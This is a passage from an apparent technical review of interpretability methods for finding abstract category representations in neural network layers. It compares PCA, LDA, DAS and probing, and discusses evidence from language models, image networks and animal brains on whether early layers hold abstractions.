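In the two-unit layer, PCA on all the inputs mostly finds the nuisance. Among inputs with the same s, the term 3s is constant, so unit 1 varies with the category and unit 2 varies only through noise. PCA on these inputs gives unit 1's axis as the first component, with about 99% of the variance. To use that axis on all inputs, where 3s varies, the investigator must subtract unit 1's average for each value of s. This leaves the category ten standard deviations from the threshold.

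This approach needs a label for the nuisance variable, but not for the category. When the nuisance is the current token in a language model, that label is always available. The nuisance must also be nearly independent of the category, because otherwise subtracting its averages removes part of the category. Finally, the effects of the nuisance and the category must roughly add. In the three-unit layer with a large k, shape has different directions for red and blue, so there is no common direction to find by holding colour fixed.

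Yan and colleagues also tried a version of LDA that rescaled each unit separately and did not account for how units vary together. Its results were almost the same as those from class means, but full LDA could still have an advantage. In the two-unit layer, this version would still use only unit 1.

### What a fair comparison requires

A larger subspace can contain more information of every kind, so methods should use subspaces of equal dimension. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured how much size matters in a related problem. They used an encoding probe, which predicts activations from a set of properties, the reverse of an ordinary probe. They removed one group of properties at a time and measured how much the explained variance fell.

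One of the models Shen and colleagues studied was wav2vec2, which processes speech. They described each word with 100 numbers and each short stretch of sound with 25. When they used PCA to reduce the word description to 25 numbers, it kept only about 57% of its original contribution, and with ten numbers it kept about 29%. Some of that loss must be real information about words, but comparing the full descriptions would partly have measured their size. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than rankings of different properties.

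The subspace's dimension also affects the results of swaps. In RAVEL, using a larger share of the dimensions generally changed the target attribute more often but also disturbed the other attributes more. Researchers can test each method at several sizes and include a random subspace of each size as a control.

The methods also need to be compared on the same amount of data, because scarce examples hurt some methods more than others. The colour questions had only 110 training examples, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that this is why PCA did so badly on them. The science questions support this explanation, because they had the same format and variables but 2,251 training examples, and PCA did about as well as raw units on them.

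The ranking of methods can depend on what is held out, so all methods should be tested under the same conditions. On unseen entities in RAVEL, raw units scored 52.2%, while a supervised method that finds a subspace by training against a linear probe scored 48.8%. On familiar entities in unseen prompts, raw units scored 49.8% and the supervised method scored 50.9%.

All the methods should use the same layer, or the same rule for choosing one, because a variable can be much more prominent in some layers than in others. In the first two layers of Yan and colleagues' transformer, the task label explained only 3–5% of the variance that other properties left unexplained. It explained about 70% in the third and fourth layers and 42% in the last. RAVEL reports each method's score at the layer where it tested best, which probably inflates all the scores.

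A comparison should also test the methods on the same concepts. *From Directions to Regions* reports that moving activity towards a region's centre usually steers a model's text better than adding a difference of means. But the experiments with centres used concepts found by the region method, while those with the difference of means used concepts from descriptions of autoencoder features. Some concepts may be easier to steer towards than others, which could explain part of the gap.

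### Choosing a method

A sensible first step in finding an unknown category is to remove the effects of known nuisance variables, such as the current token, and run PCA on what remains. If nothing recognisable appears, NDM or a method based on regions can find structure that variance doesn't reveal. An autoencoder is more useful for finding specific features that the investigator can later group. Whichever method suggests a category, the investigator should then label new inputs and use a probe to test the category.

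Labels make the search much easier when the category is known and the conditions are balanced. Difference of means is a good baseline for a single category, and LDA is better when units share nuisance variation and there are many examples. dPCA is better for several variables, as long as the investigator also reports the interactions. Showing that the category is abstract still requires a transfer test such as CCGP.

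Claims about mechanism must be tested by changing the activations. DAS is the strongest general method in the benchmarks. Its training should include examples in which other variables must stay the same, and it still needs the usual precautions of a linear map, new test inputs and a comparison with random weights. A low score may mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong. Mueller and colleagues raise this possibility for addition, since the models may have no variable for carrying a one. After a low score, trying a different algorithm may be more informative than making the map more flexible.

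## Whether abstractions can be found in early layers

Investigators can apply any of these methods as easily to a network's first layer as to its last, but results from early layers (roughly the first third of the network's depth) are harder to interpret because these layers are so close to the input. A probe may succeed there by detecting something already obvious in the input, or it may miss a category that the layer holds in a more complicated form.

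### What a positive claim needs

A convincing claim that an early layer represents a category abstractly rests on four results:

- A linear probe reads the category better from the layer than from the raw input.
- The probe also does better than one on the same layer of an untrained network.
- The probe transfers to conditions left out of its training, and transfers better than probes on the raw input or the untrained network do.
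- Changing the activity along the category's direction changes the network's output as the category predicts.

A probe on an early layer needs to be compared with a probe on the raw input, because a layer can make the input's information easier to read but can't add to it. For an image network, the raw input is the pixels. For a language model, it is the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Attention can copy information from earlier words into the current position from the first layer on, so a fair baseline uses the embeddings of the whole text. Otherwise, a probe might seem to find the topic "animals" in an early layer when it has only found traces of the word "fur" from three words earlier.

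An early layer may also have more units than the input has values. Cover's theorem implies that the extra dimensions can make categories easier to separate, even in a layer with random weights. In VGG-16, probes on the first half of the network did about as well when the network's weights were random as when they were trained.

Subspaces in early layers pass the test of the network's output more easily than those in late layers, sometimes without representing the category. Everything the network does with a photograph depends on its early layers, so copying enough of their activity from one photograph to another will change the answer. Copying all of the first layer has the same effect as swapping the photographs. A swap is good evidence that a subspace represents a category only if it changes the category and leaves other variables alone. In BERT, for example, a subspace that seemed to represent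 whether one word implied another turned out to contain the identities of the two words. Subspaces near the input are even more likely to contain this kind of information about the input.

### What a negative result may mean

A failed search has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Typical result | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The category is absent | Linear and nonlinear probes both fail | Read more units, or other positions in the text |
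| The category is nonlinear | A nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails | Compare the nonlinear probe with a control task |
| The category is linear but not abstract | A linear probe succeeds on all conditions together but doesn't transfer | Compare the directions from different conditions |
| The method missed the category | The result changes with the method or the data | Add examples, or remove the effects of known nuisances |

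If each layer reads only the one before, any category that the output gets right must be present in every earlier layer, although a probe on a sample of units may miss it. In a language model, however, a category can be absent at one position in the text because the relevant words are elsewhere and attention hasn't yet brought their information to that position.

### Why training can make a hidden layer abstract

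One reason to expect abstraction is that a network often has to report several properties of the same input. Johnston and Fusi found in simulations that training on many classifications could produce abstract representations (*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, 2023). Wang, Johnston and Fusi then proved that this has to happen under certain conditions (*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, 2026).

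Their main proof concerns a network with one hidden layer. Each input has several yes-or-no labels, such as whether a digit is odd and whether it is large, and every combination of labels is equally common. Training minimises

‖Y − W₂φ(W₁X)‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + λ₂‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the inputs, Y the labels, φ is the activation function and W₁ and W₂ are the weights before and after the hidden layer. (W₁ also includes each unit's offset.) The first term is the error, and the other two penalise large weights. Roughly speaking, the penalty makes it costly for the hidden layer to preserve differences that the output doesn't need.

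For ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the best solutions make the similarity between two inputs depend only on how many labels they share. With two labels, the dot product of the hidden activation vectors is 4b for inputs that share both labels, 2b for inputs that share one, and 0 for inputs that share neither, where b is a constant. These values place the four label combinations at the corners of a square, which makes the parallelism score exactly 1. All odd, small digits fall on the same point, so the layer no longer distinguishes a 1 from a 3.

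The proof requires either that the inputs have no similarities to one another or that they vary at least as much along directions that match the labels as along any others. Photographs probably don't meet either condition, since lighting and background can easily vary more than the category does.

The activation function also affects whether finding the abstractions requires a population method. Wang and colleagues show that with ReLU, each active hidden unit responds to one value of one label, so examining units one at a time would find the categories. With functions that treat positive and negative values symmetrically, such as tanh, units generally mix the labels, although the population is just as abstract.

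This proof doesn't show what to expect in the first third of a deep network. A single hidden layer is next to both the input and the output, so we can't attribute its abstraction to either position. For deeper networks with unrelated inputs, Wang and colleagues found a solution in which every layer is abstract. They showed that small changes to this solution increase the loss, but not that it is the best solution or that training usually reaches it. Their theory therefore allows abstract early layers but doesn't guarantee them.

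### How abstraction changes with depth

Yang and colleagues give a more specific prediction. They studied deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, and assumed that every layer amplifies a given variable by the same factor. Let αℓ be the parallelism score for shape in hidden layer ℓ of L, and let α₀ be the score for the raw input. Then

arctanh αℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) × arctanh α₀ + (ℓ/L) × arctanh α_L.

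On an inverse hyperbolic tangent (arctanh) scale, which stretches differences near 1, the score α moves in equal steps from the input to the last hidden layer. This follows from their earlier formula, in which the ratio ν compares the interaction between shape and colour with the effect of shape alone. If every layer amplifies shape by one fixed factor and the interaction by another, each layer changes ν by the same proportion. Since arctanh α equals −½ ln ν, each layer then changes arctanh α by the same amount.

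The table applies the formula to two networks with eight hidden layers. Both score 0.9 in the last layer, but their inputs differ.

| Layer | Input with a score of 0.1 | Input with a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first network reaches a score of 0.66 after four layers and the second after one, but most of the second network's score comes from the input. An investigator who measured only the second network's first layer might therefore credit the network with an abstraction it had barely improved. In the first network, the score rises fastest in the early layers, so the theory doesn't predict that abstraction appears suddenly near the output.

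The targets the network learns to produce also matter. In this theory, by the end of training, the first of L hidden layers has moved only 1/(L + 1) of the way from the input's score to the targets' score on the arctanh scale, which is half of the way with one hidden layer and one ninth with eight. If the targets have no interaction between shape and colour, their arctanh is infinite and every hidden layer eventually reaches a score of 1, but this may take far longer than any actual training run. With an input score of 0.1, the first of eight layers would still be at only 0.51 when the last layer reached 0.999.

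Yang and colleagues tested the trend in small ResNets trained on pictures of coloured shapes, in which the size, orientation and background colours varied randomly. In networks with eight layers, the final score for shape rose from layer to layer. It also rose with depth in DINOv3, a large image transformer that they tested on similar pictures. They say the ResNet results agree qualitatively with the theory, so the tests support a gradual rise, but not necessarily one in exactly equal steps. Their Gemma 4 test used only the final residual stream, so it isn't evidence about early layers.

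Other measures can show the same gradual pattern. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which networks magnified the differences between inputs near a category boundary more with each layer. This also suggests that early layers may contain a weak form of what later layers show clearly, although magnifying these differences isn't the same as having a stable direction for the category.

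### Why activation functions weaken abstraction

Activation functions generally lower a positive parallelism score, as Yang and colleagues proved for very wide layers. An example with two units shows why. Suppose that shape s and colour c take the same values as in the three-unit layer, and that unit 1 is s + c and unit 2 is s − c before the activation function.

| Condition | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
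|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Red circle | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Blue square | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Blue circle | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Before ReLU, changing a circle into a square moves the activity by (2, 2) in either colour, which gives a score of 1. After ReLU, the same change moves it by (2, 0) for red shapes and (0, 2) for blue ones, which gives a score of 0. A probe trained on both colours can still tell squares from circles, because the sum of the units is 2 for squares and 0 for circles. A probe trained only on red shapes would read unit 1, which is 0 for every blue shape, so it could not tell blue squares from blue circles.

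The score usually falls less in a layer with many different units. If each unit weighs shape and colour by independent random amounts of the same average size, ReLU lowers the score from 1 to about 0.47 in a very wide layer. When Yang and colleagues removed an activation function in DINOv3, as they did in Gemma 4, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. DINOv3 uses GELU, which their proof doesn't cover.

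The mixing that lowers the score is also useful to the network. After ReLU, unit 1 equals ½(1 + s + c + sc). The sc term is the exclusive-or of shape and colour, which no weighted sum of the original units could produce. An early layer may have to make simple variables less abstract so that later layers can compute harder ones. To avoid underestimating abstraction, researchers can also measure activity just before the activation function.

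### A hidden rule in Llama and Qwen

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which layers of language models contain abstractions. Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on a text version of a task much like the one Bernardi and colleagues gave to monkeys. Each line contained one of four made-up words, such as "baf", followed by the correct response (left or right) and a reward of $25 or $5. After every 15 to 32 lines, the context switched without warning and the correct response to every word reversed.

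One surprising line after a switch is enough to work out the new answers for the other three words. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model's accuracy on the next new word after each switch was significantly above chance. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard.

The researchers divided each model's layers into thirds, leaving out the embeddings and the final layer. They measured how well probes for the word transferred from one context to the other, and how well probes for the context transferred from one pair of words to another. The table shows results from sessions with inference. They took the context measurements before the new word appeared and the word measurements just afterwards.

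| Part of the model | Word, transfer between contexts | Context, transfer between words | Parallelism score for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 99% | 71% | 0.23 |
| Middle third | 99% | 81% | 0.46 |
| Higher third | 99% | 93% | 0.66 |

The representation of the word in the lower third of the layers is abstract by the usual definition, but this is unsurprising. The word has just appeared in the text, so a probe on its embedding would probably transfer just as well. Zeng and Wang left out the embeddings, so their results don't include this baseline.

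The result for context is more interesting because no line of the text states the context. Transfer in the lower third of layers was 71% (chance is 50%), which suggests that something like an abstract context is already present there, although its direction varies a lot between words. This early form of context doesn't seem closely tied to success at the task, since transfer in the lower third was nearly as high in sessions without inference (69%). The difference was larger in the higher third (93% against 85%).

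Lines from the same stretch of a session also share much of their preceding text. The transfer test that Zeng and Wang describe holds out words but not whole stretches, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting which stretch a line came from. Walters raised a similar concern about time in the monkey recordings. Training the probe on some stretches and testing it on others would address this problem. Comparing the models with untrained versions would show how much of the effect comes from learning.

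### Why a transfer score can fall below chance

After the new word appeared, the lower layers looked much worse. Zeng and Wang used Bernardi and colleagues' form of CCGP with eight conditions, and models that had not been trained on the task scored 0.29 for context in the lower third of their layers, far below chance. In the earlier three-unit layer, a score that low meant that the category's direction reversed between conditions, but there is a simpler explanation for this experiment.

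The eight conditions are the four words in each of the two contexts. Each test leaves out one condition from each context and trains the probe on the other six. Suppose the layer represents the word but not the context. If the test leaves out "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2, the probe is trained on "baf" only with the label "context 2" and on "teq" only with the label "context 1", so it will get both wrong.

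| Conditions left out | Number of tests | Accuracy if the layer represents only the word |
|---|---|---|
| The same word in both contexts | 4 | 50% |
| A different word in each context | 12 | 0% |
| All tests | 16 | 12.5% |

A layer with no information about context would therefore score 0.125, not 0.5. The observed 0.29 is between the two, as we would expect if the word dominates the activity and context has a weaker effect. This score isn't evidence that the lower layers represent context in reverse, and it doesn't show that context is absent.

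Ordinary decoding of the context in the lower third was also below 50%, at 45% in sessions with inference and 35% in those without. A milder version of the same problem may be responsible. Holding out some examples of "baf" in context 1 can leave the training set with more examples of "baf" in context 2 than in context 1, which pushes the probe towards the wrong answer on the held-out examples.

Zeng and Wang also removed the directions related to the word, response and reward from the activity. CCGP and the parallelism score for context then partly recovered, which supports the idea that the word was hiding the context. Removing the same number of random directions didn't have this effect. The analysis wasn't specific to the lower third, but it resembles Yan and colleagues' success with PCA after they removed the effect of the current token.

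### Training layers to be abstract

Zeng and Wang also tried to create the abstract arrangement directly by training the models to make the directions for context, response and reward parallel across conditions, without training them to predict the text. They applied this constraint to different parts of each model and measured accuracy on the first new word after the model had seen evidence of a switch.

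| Layers constrained | Gain in accuracy | P-value, corrected for four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.048 | 0.100 |
| Middle third | 0.166 | 0.0052 |
| Higher third | 0.206 | 0.0052 |
| All layers | 0.178 | 0.0052 |

Constraining the lower third of the layers produced hardly any abstraction there. CCGP rose only from 0.29 to 0.36 and the parallelism score from 0.14 to 0.28, whereas constraining the higher third raised its parallelism score to about 0.87. The experiment shows that this kind of training works poorly on lower layers, but not whether abstraction in those layers would help.

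To apply the constraint, the researchers had to supply each line's context during training. The gains in the other layers may therefore have come partly from the models learning to identify the context, and not only from its direction becoming more consistent.

In a separate experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models to predict responses and rewards in new sequences from the task, without any constraint on their geometry. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Context became easier to decode in the middle and higher thirds, while decoding in the lower third hardly changed. The models improved greatly without a visible change in the lower layers, though the current word may have hidden a small change there.

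### Words and phrases in early layers

Lower layers of language models seem to contain categories spread over several units. In their 2023 paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few units, on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. By varying that limit, they could estimate how widely the model spread each feature.

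"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" describes features in early layers that depended on combinations of units, each of which also responded to many unrelated things. For example, several units together could pick out the phrase "social security", though none did so reliably alone. In middle layers, some single units seemed to be dedicated to broader properties of the text, such as its language. Searching one unit at a time is therefore especially likely to miss features in early layers. But a two-word phrase is still close to the input, and finding one doesn't show that the layer has a category that holds across different wordings.

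NDM found a topic subspace in the fifth of GPT-2's 12 layers, and this subspace represents something broader than a phrase. But without a comparison with the embeddings, we can't tell how much the model had added by that layer to the topic information already in the individual words.

### Ethical judgments at different depths

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) studied a more complex category, moral judgment, in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes on six language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to predict the correct judgment for scenarios in one of five areas: deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality.

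In Llama-3.3-70B, probe accuracy generally rose with depth and was highest in the last third, reaching 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Deontology peaked earlier, at layer 30 of 80, which is outside the first third. In the smaller models, accuracy levelled off by about layer 20. Xu and colleagues also tested each probe on the other four areas. Transfer was best about 65% of the way through every model, then declined as the representations became more specialised. At that depth in Llama, the deontology probe classified virtue examples correctly 67% of the time, while the commonsense morality probe was almost at chance on justice (51%).

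Follow-up checks by Xu and colleagues weaken these results as evidence that moral abstractions develop late. The probes' predictions often changed when the researchers reworded a scenario without changing its meaning, so the probes partly relied on surface features of the text. Moving the models' activity along the probes' directions changed whether the models preferred answer A or B, but did not improve their ethical accuracy.

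The researchers argue that their probes don't rely on surface cues, because such probes would transfer equally well between all areas and theirs didn't. But the five sets of scenarios have different formats, so probes that relied on wording could also transfer well between some sets and badly between others. The study also didn't use control tasks. Its depth profile may partly show where the models represent the question format, and its low scores in early layers are weak evidence for or against ethical categories there.

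### Early and late areas of the brain

Brains are a rough comparison, because sensory information also passes through a series of areas. In *Task-specific invariant representation in auditory cortex*, Heller, Hamersky and David (2023) recorded 481 neurons in the primary auditory cortex of ferrets and 377 in a later, non-primary area. The ferrets had to lick when they heard a tone hidden in noise and ignore noise alone. The researchers compared these trials with periods when the ferrets listened to the same sounds without doing the task.

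Single neurons showed no clear pattern. In both areas, about a quarter of them distinguished the tone from noise alone. Doing the task changed this ability in roughly 10% of neurons, improving it in some and worsening it in others. The researchers then projected the activity of each group of neurons into a small subspace that captured the differences between average responses to the sounds and the variation that neurons shared.

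In the primary area, all the sounds became easier to tell apart when the ferrets did the task, including tones that differed only in how much noise covered them. In the non-primary area, the improvement was significantly larger for the distinction that mattered for the task, tone versus no tone. That improvement was also correlated with how well the ferrets performed, but the researchers found no such correlation in the primary area.

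Heller and colleagues interpret this as a general improvement early on, with later areas selecting what the task requires. They measured how well a decoder separated the sounds but did not test whether a decoder trained at some noise levels worked at others, so the study is only indirect evidence about abstraction. The primary auditory cortex is also not much like a network's first layer, because the signal passes through several stages between the ear and the cortex.

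Yang and colleagues analyzed existing recordings from two visual areas in macaques, using a measure closer to the ones in this section. They studied two categories, whether an object was natural and whether it had limbs. Both had higher parallelism scores in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier area, and probes also transferred better in the inferior temporal cortex. Like the ferret study, this study compares a later stage with a somewhat earlier one, and neither stage is close to the sensory input.

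### An early layer that passes most of the tests

The clearest positive case comes from Geiger and colleagues, who used DAS on a small network with three hidden layers and found that the first layer represents whether two objects match. A linear probe on the raw input generally can't read this, because a match depends on the combination of the two objects, as in an exclusive-or. The result also passes the activation-swapping test and the comparison with small untrained networks.

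The researchers scored DAS on its training pairs and didn't test whether the results transfer to kinds of objects left out of the search.

This network had to compute the variable immediately, because it had only two more hidden layers in which to compare the pairs and produce an answer. Comparing two objects that are both in the input may take only one layer. Inferring the hidden context in Zeng and Wang's task takes more steps, because a model must combine words, responses and earlier lines. The number of steps needed to compute a category may therefore predict where it first appears better than a fixed fraction of the network's depth does.
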